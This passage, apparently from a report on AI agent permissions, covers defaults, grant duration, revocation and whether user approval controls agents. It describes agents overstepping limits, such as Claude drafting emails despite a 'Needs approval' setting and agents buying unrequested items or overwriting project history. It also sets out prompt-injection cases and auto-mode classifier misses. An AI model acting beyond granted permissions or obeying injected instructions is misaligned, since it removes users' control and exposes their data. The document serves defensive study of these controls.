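The average of 0.68 is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Later work on nudges, which include defaults, shows how much this can inflate an average. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz, Hahnel and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.43. *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš, Stanley and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data with a correction for unpublished results, and the average fell to 0.04, with an interval from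 0.00 to 0.14. This figure covers nudges of every kind, so it should not replace the estimate for defaults. Maier and colleagues also found enough variation that some nudges could still work well.

Defaults do seem to matter often, but it is unclear how much they matter in a case like the employee's. The 2019 analysis predates agents of this kind, and her situation differs from the usual experiment. Someone who wants help with her mail has a reason to look for the switch, which should weaken the effect of a default of "off". Nobody has such a reason to look for a setting that users never see, such as whether Claude Code exports usage records, so its default may be much less likely to be changed. The finding about recommendations could also apply to owners and administrators. An owner who finds the extension allowlist off may well conclude that Anthropic thinks most companies don't need it.

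### When the vendor changes the default

If many people never change a default, a vendor that changes it alters what happens on all their machines at once. Microsoft did this to its testers with the six folders. The testers had turned on a feature that gave agents access to them on request, and a later build started asking the testers for consent. Few people would object to a change that limits agents' access, but one that expands it could arrive the same way, in an update that the user installed for other reasons.

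An explicit policy can protect a company when a vendor changes a default. From version 26H2 of Windows 11, the backup of Windows settings is on by default on eligible devices, as Microsoft's *Windows news you can use* (2026) confirms. The backup saves supported settings and the list of apps installed from Microsoft's store. Help Net Security's *Windows settings backup is on by default starting with Windows 11 26H2* (2026) reports that Windows still follows any policy that explicitly turns the backup on or off. A company that had turned the backup off by policy before upgrading therefore keeps it off, while one that had relied on the old default gets the backup.

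The same precaution makes sense for agents. A company that wants the Windows agent switch to stay off, or wants Claude Code to load no servers from users, should set that explicitly in a policy even if the current default already does this. The policy protects the company if the default changes, but not if an update changes what the policy means, as version 2.1.259 of Claude Code did for servers in a fixed set.

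### Opposite defaults for capability and monitoring

Starting a capability off mainly protects people who don't need it. If the employee's colleagues never use an agent for mail, a mail server on their laptops gives them no benefit, but an attacker could still misuse it through a malicious message. Having to turn the server on also gives a person a chance to learn what it does. That helps only if the person who decides also bears the risk, which the device-wide Windows switch does not ensure.

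Leaving a capability off by default also has drawbacks. People who would benefit from it may never find it, and those who want it may resort to something worse, such as pasting a mailbox password into a script. A company that keeps the mail server off should make it easy to request.

Protective features, by contrast, should start on, because the people who most need them may be the least likely to open the settings. Microsoft makes this case for Windows as a whole, arguing that agents inherit the system's protections without extra work from anyone. Its most relevant example for agents is Defender, the built-in antivirus program, which Microsoft says now guards against prompt injection in real time, including for consumers who use it as their main antivirus. Microsoft doesn't say how many of these attacks Defender stops, so its value to the employee is hard to judge. But if it stops any, it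 will stop more when it is on by default than when users have to turn it on.

Monitoring belongs with the protective features, which should start on, but Claude Code starts with it off. A company gets usage records only after it configures an export, and those records include the names of MCP servers and tools only if it also sets `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`. A company that keeps the defaults has the widest range of capabilities and no export to show which of them its employees use.

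A serious objection to turning on all monitoring by default is that records of what an agent did can also be records of what an employee read, wrote and asked about. If people tend to keep default settings, few will turn the recording off. The objection is much weaker for a list of tool names and times than for a log of every prompt, though such a list can show only that the agent called `send_message` at 14:05, not to whom it wrote. For a company laptop, a sensible compromise is to record tool names from the first call and tell employees so, and to record contents only after a deliberate decision for a stated reason.

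Microsoft's execution containers let a developer set blocking and recording separately. Clubic describes three modes. "Enforcement" blocks whatever the policy does not allow. "Learning" blocks the same operations and records each refused attempt. "Permissive" lets the operations through and records them, so that a developer can see what an agent needs before writing stricter rules. Other Windows protections still apply in this mode. The activity reports are available only on Windows, and only for the lightest type of container.

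Permissive mode is a poor starting point for an agent that reads mail from strangers. It doesn't disrupt tasks during a trial, but a malicious message could do damage that the mode would record without preventing. In learning mode, some tasks fail in the first week, but the developer gets a list of refused requests to approve or leave blocked.

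## Granting permission and setting how long it lasts

When the employee allows `read_messages`, her click fixes four separate things, though the dialog may mention only one or two of them.

| Part of the grant | A narrow choice | A broad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tool or resource | `read_messages`, for one mail folder | Every tool, for the whole mailbox |
| Conditions | Only messages from known suppliers, at most 20 a day | None |
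| Who decides on each call | The employee | A rule that always says yes |
| Duration | One call | Until someone withdraws it |

Few people would want the narrow choice in every row, because the employee would have to approve each request to read her mail. But the rows are independent, and a broad choice in one can be reasonable if the choice in another is narrow.

### What the grant covers

Many products let users choose only broadly which resources an agent can access. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes current agents as having either all the functions of a service and all the content of a web page, or no access. That description is too sweeping for MCP clients, where the employee can allow `read_messages` and keep a prompt for `send_message`. It is more accurate within a single tool, since she can't limit `read_messages` to one folder unless the server's developer has built in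 that option.

The per-agent options in the Windows preview have a similar limit. The user's choice of "Allow Always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" applies to all six folders in her profile together, so she cannot share Downloads and keep Documents private. No option allows reading without writing. Even under "Never allow", the agent can still access any folder that every signed-in user can reach, such as the public profile.

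None of the three options has an end date, although Microsoft's principles on the same page say that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound". As of December 2025, "Ask every time" came closest to meeting that principle, but it required a prompt for every request.

Conditions can limit a permission without narrowing the resource it covers. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reviews Bounded Agents, a system that tracks a session's history, scope and budgets and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. For the employee, a rule of this kind could stop the agent from writing to outsiders once it has read internal mail. Because the leak requires both of her tools, a separate yes or no for each tool cannot address it, but this rule would.

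A condition for granting permission is only as reliable as the information it depends on. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for a tool call if the tool's definition marks it as destructive. The server's developer writes that mark and could omit it through carelessness or malice. The rule therefore mainly protects users from destructive tools whose developers are honest and careful.

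### Who decides on each call

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes three common ways of deciding what an agent may do: the user approves each action as it comes up, a model reviews actions automatically, or the user writes reusable rules in advance, such as "never delete". The paper argues for enforced rules on the grounds that an instruction in ordinary language does not necessarily limit the agent, and that a person who steps in after the agent has started may be too late.

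Products often combine these methods. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agents as of April 2026 and found policy specification in 14, runtime approval in 15 and scope configuration in 16, so at least 12 of the agents use two or more.

Codex combines these methods. As of June 2026, it had a sandbox that limited what commands could reach and an approval policy that set when Codex had to stop and ask for approval. Requests went to the user by default, but the user could set `approvals_reviewer` to `auto_review` to send eligible ones to a reviewing model instead.

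The reviewer checks only actions that already need approval, such as leaving the sandbox or calling a tool with side effects. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. The reviewer looks for data leaks, attempts to find credentials, lasting damage to security and destructive actions. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed where the policy allows them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the policy denies critical-risk actions. If the reviewer fails or times out, the action does not run.

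*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang, Roesner and colleagues, 2025) presents another approach, a system that predicts a user's permission decisions from a few of her earlier ones. In the study, participants trained an imagined future assistant to share data in areas such as health and finance. Fewer were willing to let it apply permissions automatically when it made mistakes. This is sensible, because a wrong prediction can give away data that the user would have refused to share.

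A company may later need to find out who decided whether to allow a tool call. The `tools/call` message does not record this, but Codex can export an event for each decision, showing whether the call was approved or denied and whether the decision came from the user or the configuration. This export is off by default.

### Proposals that rarely let users change their minds

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 systems that let individual users have their own permission policies. Twelve were described in preprints, eight in peer-reviewed papers, and one was an open-source program without a paper. Roesner had co-written two of the papers. They searched from April to early June 2026 for a representative set, so they may have missed relevant work.

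They break each system into three stages. In the specification stage, the user states a policy, such as "don't send my attachments to anyone outside the company". In the derivation stage, the system turns her words or choices into an internal rule. In the enforcement stage, it checks what the agent does against that rule. A policy can fail at any stage. For example, a model that translates her sentence may misread "outside the company", and even a correct rule gives little protection if a model enforces it unreliably.

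Most of the 21 systems focus on one or two of three aims: less work for the user, unambiguous policies, and deterministic enforcement. Of the twelve that try to reduce the user's work, six accept policies in ordinary language, five predict a policy from the task or its context, and one is the prediction system by Wu and colleagues. Eleven systems state policies in a formal language, which helps to avoid ambiguity. Twelve enforce policies deterministically, either with ordinary program code or by asking the user. None fully achieves all three aims, though Michael and Roesner think AC4A and a system called Prudentia come close.

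Withdrawing permission got much less attention. Only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it: IronCurtain, AC4A, IsolateGPT, MiniScope, Progent and GAAP. IsolateGPT and MiniScope allow changes only between sessions. If the employee keeps one session open all week and changes her mind about a permission on Tuesday, she has to end the session before she can change it.

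Two other systems update their policies from the user's answers while the agent works, but the user can't prevent or reverse an update, so one hasty click can become a lasting rule.

The count depends on what each system's documents describe. A research prototype may lack a revocation button because its developers were testing something else, and a company could add one. But several of these designs have the user set a permission once, even though an employee's projects, suppliers and software all change.

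### Five commercial agents in May and June 2026

Michael and Roesner also tested five products from late May to early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They set up each one in a clean environment with a new account. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account created for the experiment and gave the desktop agents access to a local folder. After trying tasks under each available setting, they withdrew the permission and repeated the tasks to see whether they failed.

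Overall, the products did better than the research proposals at letting users change permissions later, but Claude Cowork was a marked exception. Users who had allowed it to read or delete files in a folder could not withdraw that access inside the app. A new session started without the permission, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and still had it when reopened. A warning in the app gave the impression that starting a new task would end the permission, which was true only of the new task. As far as Michael and Roesner could determine, users could permanently withdraw access only through the operating system's controls, where available, or by uninstalling the app.

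"For this session" therefore has a clear meaning only if sessions end. If the employee can reopen a March session in October, a permission she gave in March still applies whenever she returns to that session. She might easily miss this, because the permission doesn't apply in her new sessions.

The Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when that permission was set to "Needs approval". In the browser's log, the request was marked `approvalRequired: false`. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. The only way they found to prevent it was to block the tool.

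They conclude that a model was silently reviewing the requests. The log is good evidence that the product skipped the prompt, but it does not show what made the decision. When they asked Claude, it said it had inferred permission from their instructions. That is weaker evidence, since a model's account of why something happened can be wrong. The action was also minor, because a draft stays in the mailbox until someone sends it. But a user who selects "Needs approval" has asked for a prompt, and if a product can skip it for drafts, she has to guess which other actions it might skip it for.

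In Codex, by contrast, automatic review was a visible setting that was off by default and that users could switch off at any time. But it covered every tool in the session, so the employee could not have a model review file edits while she approved each call to `send_message` herself.

ChatGPT's chat mode required the user to approve every action that involved a permission and offered no way to do so in advance. It could also refuse an action the user wanted. When Michael and Roesner asked it to send an email worded like a common prompt injection, it declined and cited OpenAI's safety checks. In agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they could not set any permissions. ChatGPT opened Gmail there without asking, although chat mode needed permission to do so.

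These findings describe products as they were in May and June 2026, and the Claude result was repeated in July. Michael and Roesner warn that commercial agents change fast and may not behave the same way twice. Their paper cites pages they read as late as October 2026, but it mentions no fix or reply from Anthropic and no test after July. A company that relies on one of these settings should repeat the test on its own version. It can give the agent a folder of worthless files, withdraw the access, reopen the old session and ask for the same task again. The chatbot result came from Claude in a browser with a Gmail connection, so it may not apply to a local mail server in Claude Desktop.

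Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 commercial web agents, *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (CHI, April 2026), had found similar problems. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, these included permissions that were too coarse and revocation options that were deceptive or missing. The survey also found a gap between what users authorised in the interaction and what took effect in the system. The employee would meet such a gap if she approved one reply in a chat window while the connection behind it gave access to her whole mailbox. A deceptive revocation option is harder to notice than a missing one, because it can persuade her that access has ended when it has not.

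### How much longer than necessary

A standing grant for a regular task is valid for much longer than the task takes. Suppose the employee has the agent answer suppliers' questions every Monday, which takes 15 minutes. If she has chosen "always allow", the grant is valid for all 10,080 minutes of the week (7 × 24 × 60), 672 times as long as the task needs.

The next table compares other durations, assuming that each Monday's task takes 20 calls to `read_messages`.

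| Duration of the grant | Minutes open each week | Open time compared with need | Prompts each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | Only while calls run | Less than 1 | 20 |
| 15 minutes | 15 | 1 | 1, or more if the task overruns |
| One hour | 60 | 4 | 1 |
| One day | 1,440 | 96 | 1 |
| Always | 10,080 | 672 | None after the first |

Limiting permission to one hour instead of "always" requires one click a week from the employee and cuts the time it stays open by more than 99 per cent. Shortening the limit to 15 minutes adds little benefit and risks an interruption halfway through a reply. Approving every call takes 20 clicks.

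The ratio gets worse if she stops doing the task. If she stops after ten weeks and the grant stays for a year, she needed access for 150 minutes but left it open for 524,160 minutes, about 3,500 times as long.

The figure of 672 measures time, not danger. A local server can run only while the laptop is on, so in a 40-hour week the ratio would be 160. More importantly, a malicious email does its harm when the agent reads it, which may well be during the 15 minutes when the grant has to be open, and expiry can't prevent that. Expiry helps during the rest of the week, when the employee might ask the agent to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions to search her inbox. A standing grant would let `read_messages` run without a prompt, but if the grant has expired, she is asked about her mail during an unrelated task and has a good reason to say no.

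If the server connects to her mail account through OAuth, a common way of giving apps limited access without a password, the mail provider also holds a permission, separate from the client's grant. Security Point Break's *the app you forgot about is still reading your email* (2026), a blog post, reports that such permissions often last until the user finds and revokes them. It quotes Aaron Parecki, a longtime contributor to OAuth, as saying that they "tend to last a very long time". A one-hour grant in Claude Desktop would not shorten the provider's permission.

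### Permissions that end by themselves

A time limit is the simplest way to end a permission, but it suits some tasks badly. The employee can't always predict how long a task will take, and the agent may need her mail only for the first few minutes. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes ending access when the agent finishes the part of the task that needed it.

His system, PORTICO, is a monitor that sits between a coding agent and its tools. It starts from an explicit contract for the task, which sets out the initial permissions, the rules for granting more, the conditions that mark a step as complete, and the actions that are always forbidden. If the agent requests something extra and the rules allow it, PORTICO issues a handle, a reference that works only for the current stage of the task. Once the step is complete, the handle disappears from the list of things the agent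 can call. If the agent tries to use an old handle, PORTICO rejects the call before it has any effect.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. On the tasks that tested withdrawal, both had the same success rate. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its step had closed, while the other system allowed all ten. Ten attempts in controlled tasks is a small test, and PORTICO was built to block them. The equal success rate is more useful, because it suggests that early withdrawal did not hinder the agent on these tasks.

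For the supplier's question, such a monitor could close `read_messages` once the agent had found the relevant email and only then open `send_message`, so the agent would never hold both permissions at once. But it would still have the text it had already read and could put it in its reply. PORTICO also assumes that every action goes through the monitor and that its catalogue describes each tool's effects correctly. A command line with a copy of the mail credential would break the first assumption.

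Codex's cloud version uses a simple form of the same idea. According to OpenAI, as of June 2026, Codex made the credentials a user configured for a cloud environment available during setup and removed them before the agent began to work. This suits a password that only an installation script needs, but it would not suit the mail server, which has to log in while the agent is working.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, propose in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an agent keep its access rights only while it meets set measures of trustworthiness. If its reputation score suddenly drops, or a monitoring system flags suspicious behaviour, "circuit breakers" immediately cancel its active access tokens and those of any agents to which it has passed work. An agent that passes on part of a task may hand over only the permissions that part requires. Under the proposal, users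 should be able to withdraw consent at any time, subject to the terms of their agreement and possible exit penalties.

The paper proposes a design for a future network of agents and reports no test of these mechanisms. The design depends on scoring trust well. A score that reacts too slowly cancels access only after the damage is done, and one that is too sensitive interrupts honest work. Trust scores also don't end forgotten permissions. If the employee's mail agent does nothing for six months, it keeps its access because its record is still clean.

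Disuse is a better trigger in that case, and Android has used it since version 11, released in 2020. When someone hasn't used an app for a few months, Android withdraws its sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera or location. The app has to ask again the next time it needs them. Users can exempt individual apps.

A similar reset for agents would end the permission for the mail task that the employee gave up after ten weeks. It would not lower the ratio of 672 while she still ran the task every Monday, because her grant would still count as in use. "Unused" is also harder to define for an agent. A phone app is normally in use when a person opens it, but a scheduled agent can call `read_messages` every hour for a year while nobody reads its summaries. The reset should therefore count time from when a person last started, changed or renewed the task, and ignore the agent's own calls.

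Engineers are also discussing how to build permissions for agents into the standards that online services use. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) find fundamental mismatches between what agents need and what OAuth 2.0 provides in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*. IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026) includes optional "missions", in which the agent states in ordinary language what it intends to do. A server that represents the user passes this statement, with the history and justification, to a person or an AI system for a decision, and each later request is judged against the statement. A stated purpose gives the user a point at which to end the permission, such as when the supplier has an answer. Both texts are Internet-Drafts, working documents that may change or lapse without becoming standards.

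When a permission expires or is revoked, an agent may still have the same capability through another permission, just as it may after a tool is blocked. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that treats permissions as links in a network. If one link is cut, an agent keeps its access to a shared agent as long as an independent route remains valid. This prevents the end of one employee's permission from breaking a colleague's work.

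### What expiry costs

When a permission expires, someone must decide whether to renew it before the work can continue. One prompt a week is no burden, but an employee with 15 weekly tasks that each use two tools would get 30. Frequent prompts can tire people into approving without looking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, identifies time and fatigue among the factors that affect how closely they monitor an agent.

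How long a permission lasts should therefore depend on what could go wrong. Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting low-risk, predictable work proceed with little interruption and requiring more attention from people as the stakes or uncertainty rise. They class drafting an email as reversible and sending one to an outsider as irreversible. For the employee, it would be sensible to allow `read_messages` for an hour from the start of each Monday's task and to require separate approval for every message the agent sends.

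Unattended work is harder to handle. If she schedules the task for six on Monday morning and the grant expires the Friday before, nobody is there to renew it when the task starts. The client can wait, which leaves suppliers without an answer until she arrives, or it can refuse and let the job fail. Some people depend on agents that work this way all the time. *Delegated personal agents* (Alcorn, 2026) describes one that acts continuously, and often unattended, across a single person's accounts.

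A user whose jobs keep failing may turn off approval prompts altogether. Codex has one setting that never asks for approval but keeps the sandbox, and another that also removes the sandbox. Michael and Roesner point to a comparable mode in Claude Code that bypasses permissions with no model reviewing the agent's actions. If a strict expiry rule leads the employee to use one of these modes, she is more exposed than she would have been with a standing grant for one tool.

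Unattended jobs need a permission that matches their schedule. The employee could allow `read_messages` on Mondays from 6:00 to 6:30 until the end of the quarter. The permission would then be open for twice as long as the task needs, compared with 672 times as long if it were open all week, and she would renew it only four times a year. Neither the three Windows options nor the Claude chatbot's three settings allow this. The agent would leave its replies as drafts, because sending would have to wait for her.

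The client should also warn her before the grant expires at the end of the quarter. A reminder on the last Friday lets her decide whether she still wants the task. If the job stops without notice, she has a reason to choose "always" next time.

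## Checking whether user approval works as control

Asking the employee to approve every message the agent sends works as control only if her answer depends on what each request contains and she would refuse a bad one. Her click on "Allow" for `send_message` doesn't show whether she would also have allowed a message that sent the company's price list to a stranger.

A user can read an approval prompt carefully and still approve something she has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the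 file name looks ordinary. The prompt shows only this last step, so she can't tell from it that the file breaks her instruction.

### What practitioners say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107 people, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. (The answers add up to more than 100%, so some people chose more than one.) Separately, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

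These habits are self-reported, and the survey gives a reason to doubt the answers. About 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, far more than said they read requests carefully. If both answers are accurate, many people feel attentive without reading each request closely. Salerno and colleagues think the survey probably underestimates the share who had become less careful.

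The survey recruited volunteers through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, so people with strong views on permissions may be over-represented. It also skipped the permission questions for anyone who said they had never noticed a permission request from an agent. Some of those people may use products that rarely make such requests, but others may be the least attentive users.

All the respondents work in software, but the employee may not. She is probably a better judge of a letter to a supplier than of a shell command. However, 58.9% of the respondents said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which means many of them would not have installed her mail server.

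### Why a high approval rate proves little

Salerno and colleagues also cite Claude Code users' 93% approval rate for permission prompts. This figure often comes up in discussions of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many of them. It comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which mentions it in passing and gives no period, sample or breakdown by type of request. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a rate of 97% and described it as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

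Anthropic adds that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which makes the rate very hard to interpret. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 requests are harmful. The table shows four imaginary users.

| User | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Judges perfectly | 10 of 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Refuses whatever looks odd, including all the harmful requests | 10 of 10 | 60 | 93% |
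| Refuses only what is inconvenient | 0 of 10 | 70 | 93% |

Two of these users approve 93% of requests, but one refuses every harmful request and the other refuses none of them. The user with perfect judgement approves more than 93%. Nobody can tell from an approval rate whether users are careful without also knowing how many requests were harmful and how many of the harmful ones they refused.

The approval rate also leaves out every request that never produced a prompt. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. This could make the 97% rate more or less worrying. If people silence only routine prompts, the rate is more worrying because the remaining prompts should include more doubtful requests, but if careless users silence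 everything, it is less worrying because the remaining prompts go mostly to careful people.

Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people do push back on some dialogs. But a user can reject a plan just because they want the work done differently, so the gap doesn't show how much harm users allow when they approve individual requests.

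### How many harmful requests people approve

To test whether user approval works as control, someone has to plant a harmful request and see what people do. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it never ran anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

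The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is much better evidence of fatigue than a high approval rate, because the testers should have refused every one of these requests. However, those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the result to support a change in its product. The employee might be more careful with her own mailbox, but 13.6% would have to improve a lot to be reassuring.

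A simple calculation separates two ways of missing a harmful request. The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a user attends to 30% of requests and, when she attends, recognises 80% of the harmful ones:

share stopped = 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24

The other 76% of harmful requests pass. If she learned to recognise every harmful request she looked at, 70% would still pass because she would overlook them. Doubling her attention to 60% would help more, cutting the share that passes to 52%. If an attacker can try three times, with the same odds each time, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.24³, or almost 99%.

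The calculation assumes she is no more likely to attend to a harmful request than to a harmless one, which may be too pessimistic. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. But an attacker will try to make a request look expected, as in the invoice example.

Hossain and colleagues tested something close to the recognition half of the calculation. They asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests, and because this was their assigned task, the volunteers should have been paying close attention. Each made 12 decisions, half of them on malicious requests, and saw one of four kinds of prompt.

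| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

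In the invoice case, the prompt in the last row shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the approved auditor. The user's instruction appears on the same screen, and she has to compare the two herself.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging that information may also have helped, but the adjusted difference from the log was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so there may have been no effect. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the consequence view, the same as with the log.

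Even so, a prompt with a short description is a poor basis for control, because people whose only task was to review requests still approved more than half of the unsafe ones. Reviewing 30 requests a week with the better prompts takes about 17 minutes instead of 8, which the employee could spare. A programmer with 100 requests a day would need 55 minutes, and would probably stop reading long before that.

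### Asking less often

Yan's experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* suggests that showing fewer prompts may not be enough if people get tired of them. In the experiment, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and went beyond what the user had asked for.

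One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The group that had written rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 53.9% for the group with the reviewing model and 59.6% for the group that decided on every action. After adjustment, the rule-writers were 20.1 percentage points behind the group that decided on every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). This difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between the rule-writers and the reviewing-model group did not.

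Most of the overreaching requests that went ahead did so because participants approved them when prompted. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most overreaching requests came back to them as prompts, and they approved 133 of these 199 requests. Only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked both overreaching requests and no useful ones, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask". Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so that feeling did not indicate how much overreach they stopped.

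Yan could not establish why the rule-writers approved so much, because the study didn't ask for their reasons. They may have felt they had already dealt with the risk. The sample was also not fully random, because a later round of recruitment added people only to the rules group. The result was similar in the original random sample, but that had just 16 rule-writers.

The reviewing-model group is a more direct test of whether seeing fewer prompts helps. Its members saw 10 prompts instead of 18 and spent an average of 12 seconds on each, compared with about 8 seconds in the group that decided on everything. They still approved 46.1% of the overreach they saw, while the other group approved 40.3%. The extra time evidently didn't make people stricter. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and reducing the number could help more when someone would otherwise see hundreds.

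Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, either, because a user can want something she didn't think to ask for. In the group that decided on everything, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which seems sensible. No real money or data was at stake, so some participants may also have approved a lounge pass they would have refused to pay for.

Another approach is to ask at better moments. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), by Zhou and colleagues, treats confirmation as a scheduling problem and places checkpoints inside a task, so the user can catch an early error before later steps build on it. They compared this with confirmation at the end, which they found was the usual practice in agents at the time. According to Salerno and colleagues, the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checkpoints. That preference doesn't show that users would catch more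 harmful actions, but the case for earlier checks is clear for email, because a check at the end comes after the message has been sent.

Predicting the user's decisions, as the system by Wu and colleagues does, could also cut the number of prompts, but the predictions are useful only if her earlier answers reflected what she wanted. If the employee approved 40 messages without reading them, a system that learns from her clicks will learn to approve the forty-first. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval can come from habit or a deadline rather than a preference. It would be safer for the system to learn from a few decisions she made when she had time to think, and to check any new rule with her before using it.

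*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for comparing such designs. The researchers tested six permission assistants in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the mental effort, but no design was best in every case. The simulations can show how a design performs when users are tired, but not how quickly real people tire.

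Brigham and colleagues also give a good reason to keep a person involved. If someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, the user may be the only one who knows whether the sender is a relative. Similarly, perhaps only the employee knows that a supplier changed its accounts manager last week, and that a message from an unfamiliar address is therefore genuine.

### Handing the review to a model

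Anthropic, by contrast, took most approvals away from the user. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans started by default in auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions. An update of 22 October extended this default to most Claude apps on the same plans from the following week. Users and administrators who have set a different default keep it. If the employee's company is on a Team plan and has not set a different default, she may now see far fewer approval prompts.

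In Claude Code, auto mode lets some actions through without review, such as reading files and editing them inside the project folder. Most others go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks them. As Anthropic describes the original design, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent's explanations therefore can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and hidden instructions in an email never reach it.

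Keeping this information from the classifier limits what it can check. For example, if the employee asks for a reply to "the supplier" and the agent calls `send_message` with an address, the classifier can't determine whether the agent took the address from the supplier's email or made it up.

An early version of the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases of agents going too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it took "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. It had trouble judging how much an approval covers, a question that also arises when a user clicks to approve an action.

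In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with the testers' 13.6%. By Anthropic's counts, the testers had refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to just 89.6%. Someone who reads every request might add much more, and Anthropic wrote that the change to the early version was arguably a step backwards for such a person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

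Two of Anthropic's other comparisons are weaker. One covered sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. Also, a model graded the harm.

In the other comparison, Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with hidden instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% even with permission checks off. The models resisted nearly all of these attacks on their own, so the test provides little evidence about what auto mode adds.

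The measurements come mainly from coding, where a rule such as "never publish private code" covers many of the worst cases. With email, the classifier may not have the facts to judge whether a reply tells a supplier too much about the company's budget. It can also be hard for users to see how a model's review works, as Michael and Roesner found in commercial products. For the mail server, it would be sensible to have a model block what is clearly wrong and the employee confirm messages that have attachments or go to new recipients.

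### Limits that don't depend on attention

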